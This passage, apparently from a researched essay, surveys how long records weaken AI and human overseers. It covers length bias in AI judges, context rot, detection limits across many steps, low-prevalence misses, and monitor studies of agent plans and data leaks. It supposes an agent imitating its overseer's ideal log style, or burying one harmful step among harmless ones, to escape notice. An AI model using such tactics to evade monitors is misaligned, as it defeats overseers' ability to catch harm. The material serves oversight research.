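The models understood the task. When they mentioned the plays at all, they dismissed them as irrelevant. In a closer study of one model, Qwen3-32B, the model mostly cut back on checking its answer. Its reasoning was only 12% shorter than usual before the first proposed answer, but 36% shorter after it.

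To confirm that the filler was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly complete reasoning and had the model write them again with different amounts of filler in front. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no filler and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" less than half as often. When asked how confident it was in the same pieces of reasoning, the model gave the highest rating to 62% of them with no filler and 90% with 16,000 tokens.

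This is the opposite of the dilution effect, since the model became more confident in work that had not changed. If the same happens in an AI overseer, a long transcript would make it settle on its first impression, whatever that was, and its confidence scores from long and short transcripts would not be comparable. The evidence comes from mathematics, though, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with judgments of an agent's conduct.

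Prompting gpt-oss-120b to use maximum effort made it write about 14% more, but adding Shakespeare text still cut its reasoning in half. Training another model further on problems preceded by irrelevant text brought its reasoning back to almost its normal length, but it was still less accurate with the filler than without it. Shorter reasoning does not always lower accuracy much. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned 74% less about graduate-level science questions when an unrelated exchange came first, and its accuracy fell by less than one point.

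### Giving up in long searches

The filler in these experiments is artificial, but an agent that searches the web builds up a long record of pages, failed queries and notes, which it has to read to decide what to do next. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, followed four open models as they looked for answers to difficult questions. The models could hold 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, but often stopped long before reaching that limit. As the record grew, they increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they described as unverified. On one set of questions, 58% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways.

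Harder questions lead to longer searches, so a link between length and failure is weak evidence that length causes failure. Two other results are stronger evidence. Models also gave up on questions that they usually answered correctly in other attempts. And when Xia and colleagues had GLM-4.7 replace its record with a summary each time the record reached 32,000 tokens, the model gave up or gave an unverified wrong answer in only 1.4% of its runs, and its accuracy rose from 34% to 49%. Telling it to continue searching made almost no difference.

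Length was probably not the only cause here. Among records of similar length, models gave up more often when failed attempts made up more of the record, and failed attempts are evidence that a question is hard. The summaries also led GLM-4.7 to search more than twice as much, which must account for some of the improvement. About 42% of its runs with summaries reached the limit of 100 turns without an answer. Still, an overseer that searches a long record for wrongdoing could fail in the same way, by concluding too early that there is nothing to find.

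### Planted facts and scattered evidence

Most tests of long inputs ask a model to find something the experimenters planted. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on whole novels, explains that this is a poor substitute for real reading because the planted sentence is short and unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find.

An overseer often has a harder job. The question "Did the agent do anything harmful?" shares no words with a command that copies a file to an outside address, so the overseer can't find the command by matching words, just as a model can't when it is asked about Helsinki and the text mentions only a museum. The command may also look ordinary. To recognize it as theft, the overseer may have to connect it with an instruction near the start of the log and notice that no one gave permission later.

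A model is more likely to fail when it has to combine several facts. If it finds any one fact 96% of the time, and the verdict depends on ten of them, it will find all ten only 66% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. When scattered clues point the same way, a judge can miss one and still reach the right verdict. This may help a debate judge, but it doesn't help an overseer when a single step is harmful and every link in the explanation is necessary.

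Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence and how much in using it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is finding it, at least for systems that fetch passages before they answer. The paper extends the Helsinki type of question to texts of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. Du and colleagues' results do not really conflict with this, because the team made the evidence as easy as possible to find to see what else could go wrong, and the largest drops in performance were in small models.

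### The strongest models of late 2026

Language models became much better at finding things in very long texts during 2026. In one standard test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must return the response to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), published in March, gives scores for inputs near one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September the model of that name scored 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens and 100% on inputs half as long. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 73.8% and 91.5% at those lengths.

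Models still lose accuracy on longer inputs when they must combine many parts of the text. The GraphWalks test fills the input with a list of connections in a network. In one version, the model has to follow the connections outward from a starting point, so each step depends on the ones before. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this version with inputs of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with one million. In the other version, where the model only has to find what leads directly to a given point, it scored 97.5 with one million. As Chroma notes, a longer input in this test also means a larger network, so some of the drop from 91.1 to 79.4 may come from a harder problem rather than a longer text.

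Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra a way to keep notes and search earlier parts of a long coding session. Such tools could matter as much to an overseer as the ability to read everything at once, since a model that can search a record does not have to keep all of it in context.

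Small models still score much lower on longer inputs. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores on the Helsinki type of question. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% with 4,000 tokens to 17.2% with 32,000, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Using the question to adjust how the model represents position raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but they still declined with length. Small models matter for oversight because checking every transcript is expensive, and a developer may be tempted to use one to save money.

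It is unclear whether filler still makes the strongest models check their work less. The eight-request test can't be used to tell, because a model can pass it without forming a judgment that needs checking. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.5 points on the Olympiad problems after reading Shakespeare, so the effect may already be small in the best systems. A developer could easily find out by running the same test on its own monitor, with harmless log entries in place of the plays.

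## When a judge mistakes length for quality

Dilution weakens a judgment, so a writer with a good case has reason to leave irrelevant material out. But some judges treat length as a sign of quality, so padding improves their opinion of an answer.

### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. According to *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014), some students read three strong arguments, such as that a national accrediting board would then give the university its highest rating. Others read nine specious ones, such as that requiring the exams only of graduate students was like racial discrimination. Students who thought the exams would begin the next year found the three strong arguments more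 persuasive, but those who thought they would begin in ten years were persuaded more by the nine specious ones.

The usual explanation is that people with little at stake don't examine the arguments. They rely on the rule of thumb that a case with more arguments is better, which takes almost no effort to apply and is often right. But the effect does not always appear. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared three arguments of moderate quality with nine and found no significant main effect of the number of arguments.

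Nine arguments contain more content than three, even if the content is bad. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) came closer to varying only the number of words. In the study, 120 students read an interview in which a biology student gave three arguments against protecting the environment. The long versions of the arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 77, with essentially the same information. A week or two earlier, the students had listed what they knew about the subject and what they had done about it. The table gives their opinions after reading, on a scale from 1 to 15, with higher numbers meaning more agreement with the speaker.

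| What students could recall | Strong arguments, short | Strong arguments, long | Weak arguments, short | Weak arguments, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 3.59 | 4.92 | 4.21 | 5.86 |
| A moderate amount | 4.08 | 4.65 | 3.63 | 3.46 |
| A lot | 3.95 | 4.01 | 2.76 | 2.93 |

The extra words persuaded students who knew little and had almost no effect on those who knew a lot. The effect on the first group was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups was not, so the role of knowledge is less certain than it looks in the table. If knowledge does make a difference, that matters for debate, where judges know less than the debaters by design. The students rated the speaker of the long arguments as slightly more expert, but they did not rate the arguments as more valid. Asking an overseer whether each argument was sound might therefore not reveal that length had influenced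 the verdict.

Weaver and colleagues found the opposite effect in their own experiments. They showed 34 smokers either a US health agency's list of ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest reasons from it. On a scale from 1 to 7, smokers who saw two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.36, compared with 3.90 for those who saw all ten. Averaging predicts this result, since the weaker reasons (one was better-smelling clothes) lower the average.

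In another of their experiments, with 54 students who wanted to be fit, those who enjoy effortful thinking were more inclined to exercise after reading three strong reasons (4.99) than after reading ten mixed ones (3.66). Those who don't enjoy it leaned slightly the other way (4.21 after three reasons, 4.62 after ten), but that difference could easily be chance. Careful readers may average the strength of the arguments while careless readers count them. If so, the same padding would hurt a debater when the judge is diligent and help when the judge is hurried. However, the samples are small, and the extra reasons were weak rather than irrelevant.

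### Early tests of AI judges

The first well-known test of whether AI judges mistake length for quality used repetition. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original, so that the new answer gave every list item twice. Of the three judges tested, all now long obsolete, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

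A preference for length also distorted rankings. The AlpacaEval leaderboard ranked models by how often an AI judge preferred their answers to those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. When the baseline model received an instruction to give as much detail as possible, it beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time. With an instruction to be concise, it won only 22.9% of the time. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

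log odds of preferring the model = model term + length term + question term.

The model term represents how much better the model is than the baseline in general, and the question term allows for questions that suit one of them more than the other. The length term is

*b* × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences),

where *b* measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an answer that is ten times longer gets little more credit than one that is three times longer. After fitting the regression to the real verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculated the probability of a win for each question, and took the average.

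Suppose the model term is 0.2, the question term is −0.3 and *b* is 1. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than usual relative to the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The log odds are then 0.2 + 0.76 − 0.3 = 0.66, so the judge has a 66% chance of preferring the model. Without the length term, the log odds are −0.1 and the chance is 47.5%, so the model is favored on this question only because its answer is longer.

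With the correction, the win rate fell from 64.3% to 51.6% under the detailed instructions and rose from 22.9% to 41.9% under the concise ones. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the method can't show why a longer answer won. If a model's long answers are better because they cover more, the regression counts some of that quality as an effect of length, and the correction removes it. The method also needs many verdicts on each model, so it is better suited to correcting a ranking than a single judgment.

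### Added words and added content

Length can be evidence of quality. Suppose 60% of complete answers are over 300 words, but only 30% of incomplete ones are. A length over 300 words then favors completeness by a likelihood ratio of 2, so a judge who cannot check the content is right to use it. A judge who already knows what the answer covers learns nothing more from its length. Length also loses its value as evidence once writers learn that judges reward it, as an AI model can when developers train it on such a judge's verdicts.

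To tell whether a judge's preference for longer answers is a bias or a fair inference, researchers have to separate added words from added content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the longer answer contains filler. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the padded answer, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). In the second, the longer answer is complete and the shorter one is cut off. All the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o therefore rewarded completeness but not filler, and a blanket penalty on length would have made them worse judges.

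Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, rewrote passages to be longer or shorter while keeping their meaning. Four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, graded each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. They graded 45% to 67% of the original passages higher than human assessors had, and 5% to 12% lower. The models consistently graded summaries lower than the original passages. They graded longer versions higher if the original grade was low, but sometimes lower if it was high.

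In that second pattern, grades seem to move toward the middle of the scale, which may partly result from the method. Yu and colleagues chose passages by the grade the model had first given them, so any change to a 0 had to be upward and any change to a 3 had to be downward. The lower grades for summaries are better evidence that length matters, although a summary may lose a detail that the searcher needed. Yu and colleagues used a model to check that the summaries kept the original meaning, but the same model had written them.

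*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests, built by the research organisation RAND, that compares changes in length with other changes. Four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) scored altered versions of the same responses. The table shows how often, on average, they gave the expected score for student essays and for two sets of AI responses to dangerous requests, HarmBench and FORTRESS.

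| Change to the response | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Made longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Made shorter | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |

Dev and colleagues list verbosity among the changes that made judges inconsistent, but these figures don't show that length was the cause. On the essays and HarmBench, judges did better with longer versions than with exact copies. On FORTRESS they did worse with longer versions, but worse still with paraphrases, so rewording may explain the drop. Most of the tests used only ten responses, and the percentages don't show whether longer versions received higher or lower scores. The results show why a study of length needs a comparison with unchanged and paraphrased text, since a judge that disagrees with itself about identical essays will seem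 sensitive to almost any change.

### Comparing two answers and scoring one

A judge can compare two answers and pick the better one, or score each answer on its own. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested which format makes judges easier to mislead. They first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. Then they had OpenAI's o3-mini make the losing answer wordier without changing its facts, and asked the judges again. The rewritten answer won 35.2% of the time when judges compared the pair, and 9.25% of the time when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Confident and flattering rewrites gave nearly the same results.

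Comparing answers seems riskier than scoring them separately because it leads a judge to look for a difference even when none matters. In another test, both answers obeyed every formatting instruction, and the judges were told to assess only whether the answers followed those instructions and to ignore length. Judges gave the two answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them, even though ties were allowed.

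Judges might give identical scores because they miss small differences, so Tripathi and colleagues tested them on pairs in which one answer broke one or more instructions. When the worse answer was made to sound more assertive, judges who compared the pair became much less accurate at picking the better one, particularly if the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. Judges who scored the answers separately were about as accurate as before.

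The 35.2% figure is weaker evidence about length than it appears. The instructions for the long-winded rewrites asked for dense, sophisticated, expert language, but not for more words. There was also no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some answers may have won because o3-mini writes better than the older models whose answers it revised. The judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Still, the gap between the two formats is wide, which is a reason to expect padding to cause more trouble for a judge choosing a side in a debate than for a monitor rating one log at a time.

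Scoring answers separately does not remove the problem, because the models that marked down summaries in Yu and colleagues' study graded one passage at a time.

### Material meant to help the judge

Developers often give a judge a model answer or a rubric, which is a list of scoring criteria. This gives the judge more to read, but unlike padding it is relevant. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested whether such material can also mislead the judge. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the weaker answer in each of 1,056 pairs, drawn from 12 kinds of task. The rewrite kept the weaker answer's meaning but exploited the model answer, for instance by imitating its features. The table gives the accuracy of three of the six judges.

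| Judge | Original pairs, no model answer | Original pairs, with model answer | Rewritten pairs, no model answer | Rewritten pairs, with model answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | 74.0% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| o4-mini | 73.6% | 76.3% | 64.9% | 63.9% |

The model answer helped with the original pairs and hurt slightly with the rewritten ones. Most of the decline came from the rewriting itself, which lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 9.5 points even without a model answer. Li and colleagues emphasise that the model answer hurt models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, more than it hurt comparable ordinary models. The reasoning models were still more accurate on the rewritten pairs.

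Imitation misled the judges more in mathematics, where they had to locate an error in a solution. When Li and colleagues rewrote flawed solutions in the style of the official one, GPT-4o-mini failed in 55% of cases to locate errors it had previously located, compared with 8% when the solutions were unchanged. An agent that knew what its overseer considered an exemplary log could try to imitate that style, and it would not need to write more than an honest agent.

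Rubrics can also overload a judge. Li and colleagues gave judges role-playing dialogues with up to 20 flaws, each tied to one criterion. Judges who applied all the criteria at once never reported more than about 15 flaws. Judges who applied one criterion at a time were not limited in this way, but they reported one or two flaws in dialogues that had none. For an overseer looking for rare misconduct, those false alarms could do more harm than the missed flaws.

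### Which judges still favour length

The leading judges of 2026 show little preference for length when they compare pairs of answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including the best models available that April. All had a length bias below 0.011 under the study's one pairwise rubric. But two judges in commercial use clearly favoured answers in a particular position, even though they gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, so consistency does not prove that a judge is fair.

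The result is hard to reconcile with the Gemini scores of 0.24 to 0.44 in *Judging the Judges*. The two studies measured bias differently, and a judge might ignore ordinary differences in length but still be swayed by filler added to an otherwise identical answer. The test with added filler is more relevant to oversight.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also used filler, adding the same harmless padding to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to trick judges. The bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for models from the Chinese company MiniMax. The small model chose the right answer in only 46.3% of the original pairs, which is no better than chance, so it had little accuracy for the padding to reduce. A majority vote over five of its verdicts raised this only to 48.2%, because it usually made the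 same mistake each time. Voting helped much more against the distractors in Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, where a model's errors varied from one attempt to the next.

A judge's length bias can also vary with language. In *BabelJudge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B had a length-bias score of 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi, so a developer who tested it only in English would have thought it nearly unbiased.

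On present evidence, the bias toward longer answers is small or absent in strong judges that compare ordinary answers in English. It persists in small models, in some larger ones when the extra text is pure filler, and in at least one judge working in another language. There is less evidence about judges that score one text at a time, and most of it comes from small or older models. All of these tests used answers, essays or passages. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether monitors make the equivalent mistake with an agent's log, which would be to take a long run of checks and status messages as a sign of diligence.

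## Finding one bad step in a long record

In the payment-page example, 109 harmless calls left the chance of theft at 67% because the overseer already knew they were harmless. A real overseer doesn't know in advance which calls are harmless, so it has to examine every one, and each time it may mistake a harmless call for a theft. Harmless steps therefore make the search harder even for an overseer that is never distracted, tired or biased.

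### What each extra step costs

Suppose an overseer gives every step in a record a suspicion score. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless steps and 3 for harmful ones. The overseer flags the record if any score exceeds a threshold. With a single step, a threshold of 1.64 falsely flags 5% of harmless steps and catches 91% of harmful ones. With 110 steps, the same threshold would falsely flag 1 − 0.95¹¹⁰, or 99.6%, of clean records.

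To keep false flags down to 5% of clean records, the overseer has to raise the threshold *t* until

Φ(*t*)ⁿ = 0.95,

where *n* is the number of steps and Φ(*t*) is the chance that a harmless step scores below *t*. The chance of flagging the harmful step is then 1 − Φ(*t* − 3).

| Steps in the record | Threshold | Chance of flagging the harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 91% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 67% |
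| 50 | 3.08 | 47% |
| 110 | 3.31 | 38% |
| 500 | 3.71 | 24% |

The overseer would flag slightly more of the harmful 500-step records than this, about 28%, because a harmless step sometimes exceeds the threshold. But anyone who investigated that step would find nothing wrong with it.

Even an overseer who reasons perfectly can't avoid the loss. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the record contains one harmful step, which could be anywhere. Under the assumptions above, a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of *e*⁴·⁵, or 90. In a record with one step, that score raises the probability of harm from 10% to 91%. In a record with 500 steps, the likelihood ratio for the whole record is the average of the ratios for each step. Harmless steps have an average ratio of 1 in the long run, so one step with a ratio of 90 raises the average to only about 1.18, and the probability of harm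 rises to just 12%. The same score is much weaker evidence in the longer record because a few harmless steps will score nearly as high by chance.

These figures depend on the calculation's assumptions. It treats the scores as independent, but when an agent runs the same command forty times, the overseer has only one judgment to make. Obviously harmless steps, such as listing the files in a folder, hardly count because they are very unlikely to score high. The surrounding steps may also reveal what a suspicious step was for, which would make harmful steps easier to tell from harmless ones. If the harm were blatant enough that harmful steps scored 6 on average instead of 3, the overseer would still catch 99% of them in records of 500 steps.

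The limit of 5% per record is also a choice. A developer could treat a 500-step record as fifty records of ten steps and accept a 5% chance of a false flag in each. The overseer would then catch 67% of harmful steps instead of 24%, but 92% of clean 500-step records would contain at least one false flag for someone to investigate.

### People searching for rare targets

People become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, much as they should according to the calculation. Psychologists test this by showing people a series of pictures and asking whether each one contains a target. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later experiments that found the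 same effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions. The effect occurs in medical professionals as well as untrained volunteers.

Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

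The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the rarity of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, the opposite of what happened.

Even rarer targets are harder to find. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Harmful steps by AI agents may be rarer than 0.15%. If one coding session in fifty contains a single severe misstep among 110 calls, then only one call in 5,500, or about 0.02%, is harmful. Reading a log is different from glancing at pictures, but a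 person checking such logs call by call would have good reason to expect each call to be harmless.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because Caruso and colleagues could obtain data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified, and small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some weaker results may have gone unpublished. The shift would still matter unless it were very much smaller.

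If rarity only makes people stricter about what they report, making them less strict should reduce misses and increase false alarms. Kunar and colleagues found this in an experiment with 60 volunteers who searched for cancers in mammograms. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers, compared with 20% for most people. That group missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, but its ability to distinguish mammograms with cancer from those without did not measurably change.

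Accurate feedback has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward answering "absent" in studies that told people after every picture whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Overseers of AI agents may rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory studies may exaggerate how much overseers would shift. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and count milder cases as examples of a category that has become rare. As serious faults became less common, an overseer who did this would flag increasingly trivial ones.

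### Wandering minds and tired watchers

Mind wandering, as well as a stricter threshold, may cause people to miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

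Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and their minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once a statistical model included mind wandering, adding target rarity hardly improved its predictions of misses. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, because the competing models fitted almost equally well and two decades of research suggest such an effect. They also gave participants no feedback, which should have weakened the shift toward answering "absent" and increased the share of misses explained by mind wandering.

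Lowering the reporting threshold helps an overseer who notices a suspicious call but doesn't think it worth reporting, but not one who wasn't paying attention when the call appeared.

People also become less likely to notice signals during a long watch. Mackworth showed this in 1948 with brief signals, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (2019) cites a 15% fall in target detection within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Psychologists still disagree about why this happens (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes one view, that people mostly become less willing to report a signal rather than less able to see it.

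The decline may be smaller for someone reading a log, because a line stays on the page if the reader misses it, unlike a brief signal. Kunar and colleagues also cite evidence that radiologists reading real mammograms may not decline in this way, perhaps because the work matters to them. An overseer who expected to find real misconduct might decline less than a volunteer watching for flashes, but nobody appears to have measured how human accuracy changes over hours of reading agents' logs.

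### Plans with one wrong action

How readily a language model objects can change with the length of what it reviews. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied monitors that approve or reject an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. They took correct plans for an online shop's customer-service agent and replaced one action in each with a wrong one that the shop's software would accept. In 100 of the 200 faulty plans, the replacement was the right kind of action with a wrong detail, such as exchanging an item for a version the customer had not requested. In 60 it was a change nobody had asked for, and in 40 it was an action on another customer's account.

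Each faulty plan had a correct twin that differed only in the wrong action. Monitors reviewed the two plans separately, in windows of one, two, three, five or eight actions, and the action that differed always came last. The error was therefore the same at every length, and the correct twins showed how often a monitor rejected a correct plan. The table gives the results for the main monitor, Llama-3.3-70B. The last column comes from a follow-up test in which Han and colleagues showed the monitor what each earlier action in the window had returned.

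| Actions in the window | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Informedness | Informedness with results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 | 0.542 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 | 0.450 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 0.490 |

With a window of eight actions, the monitor caught 97% of faulty plans, but only because it rejected almost everything, including 29 of the 31 clean plans. The catch rate alone would therefore make longer windows look better than they are. Informedness was highest at two actions, probably because the extra action gave the monitor some context. With one action, the monitor sometimes rejected an exchange for a mismatch that did not exist.

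Five other monitors followed the same pattern, and each did best with one or two actions. Stronger models started with higher scores, but their scores fell just as far. Claude Opus 4.8 had an informedness of 0.953 with one action and 0.258 with five. With eight, it rejected every plan, so its informedness was zero.

At every window length, the monitor saw the same run of actions leading up to the one that differed. Earlier actions outside the window appeared as completed work with results, while those inside it appeared as plans without results. Widening the window therefore removed information, and the typical prompt shrank from about 4,900 tokens to 3,300.

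Restoring the results raised informedness at eight actions from 0.035 to 0.490, recovering about four fifths of what was lost between two actions and eight. The false rejection rate fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and the catch rate was 78%. Most of the loss therefore came from missing information, not from dilution by harmless steps. The monitor's stated reasons support this. It rejected one clean plan because it had not yet seen a certain order, although its instructions said that such gaps were normal and not evidence of error.

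The monitor sometimes rejected plans for lacking information it did not need. In 12 of the clean eight-action plans, every order number and similar detail came from material the monitor had already seen, but it still rejected 11 of them. Showing the monitor the results only partly solved the problem in a second setting, where an agent worked across several apps. It removed 38% of the rise in false rejections and raised informedness at eight actions from 0.185 to 0.349, still below the 0.501 at one action. Nearly half of the results in that setting were empty, so the monitor had less to gain from seeing them.

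Han and colleagues also tested padding directly by adding about 1,600 tokens of text, labelled as filler, to the eight-action windows in the shop. The false rejection rate rose only from 93.5% to 96.8%, and informedness stayed near zero. The monitor was already performing near chance, so this result is weak evidence about whether padding does harm. Shorter windows provide a better test, but their results were mixed. Filler lowered informedness from 0.60 to 0.50 with two actions and raised it from 0.35 to 0.50 with one. Han and colleagues do not try to explain the improvement. With only 31 clean plans, a few changed verdicts can produce differences this large.

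False alarms also build up when a monitor has more actions to check, as in the threshold calculation. In another version of the test, the main monitor labelled each action separately and rejected a plan if it faulted any of them. It rejected 16% of clean one-action plans. If its mistakes on different actions were independent, it would have rejected 58% of clean five-action plans, but it rejected 94%. This buildup of false alarms can explain part of the rise, and the missing results probably explain much of the rest.

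A stricter standard for rejecting plans would not fully correct the monitors' poorer performance on long windows. When the monitors gave each plan a probability of error from 0 to 100, all six became worse at ranking faulty plans above clean ones in the shop as the windows grew longer. The main monitor's AUROC fell from 0.81 at two actions to 0.61 at eight, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 0.99 to 0.79. In the second setting, the ranking hardly changed between two and eight actions for five of the six monitors, so longer windows mainly made them more suspicious of all plans, whether faulty or clean.

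The main result applies to monitors that review plans in batches. A log of finished work normally includes what each command returned, so reading one is closer to the condition in the last column of the table, where informedness fell from 0.599 at two actions to 0.490 at eight. A developer who removed the commands' output to shorten a log might cause the larger loss seen with plans. Eight actions is still a short record, and the study cannot show what happens over hundreds.

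### Longer records

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested monitors on records of up to 64 turns. The monitors had to decide whether an assistant serving many customers had given one customer another's private data. If a customer asks for the delivery address on file and receives a stranger's, the answer looks just like a correct one. It is equally likely to appear with or without a leak (a likelihood ratio of 1), so no monitor, however capable, can detect the leak from that record alone.

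Xu therefore showed the monitors a second run of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed, and told them to block the answer if the stated value differed between the runs. In short exchanges, the monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 90.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad cases caught and the share of sound cases approved, so chance is 50%.

Xu then put the exchange in the middle of sessions of tool calls and results that were 2 to 64 turns long. The other turns did not depend on whether there had been a leak, so they were irrelevant in the strict sense. Five of the seven monitors did about as well in long sessions as in short ones, or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, falling from near-perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones.

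The average score of the seven monitors declined smoothly, although no individual monitor's score did. The short-session scores didn't show which two monitors would fail, so a developer would have had to test each one on long records to find out. Dilution seems an unlikely cause, because the monitors had nothing to weigh. They only had to find two values and compare them, and the two monitors that failed probably lost track of one or both values.

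Even 64 turns is short for a coding agent's record. Leading models miss harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless work. Length can also cause the opposite error. *Paranoid Monitors* (2026) reports that a monitor's suspicion can rise on long, harmless records.

### Naming what to check

In a separate test with short exchanges, Xu made some leaks visible. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that their delivery address is "O+", which is a blood type. A program of about 20 lines caught every such leak, but nine language models that were asked only whether the session was safe to release averaged a balanced accuracy of 60.9%.

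Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested with and without it, the instruction raised average balanced accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%, and informedness from 0.18 to 0.68. It made no difference when the leaked value looked like a correct one, as expected, since the record then held no evidence of the leak. The models could therefore recognise most of the visible leaks, but did not check for them without the instruction.

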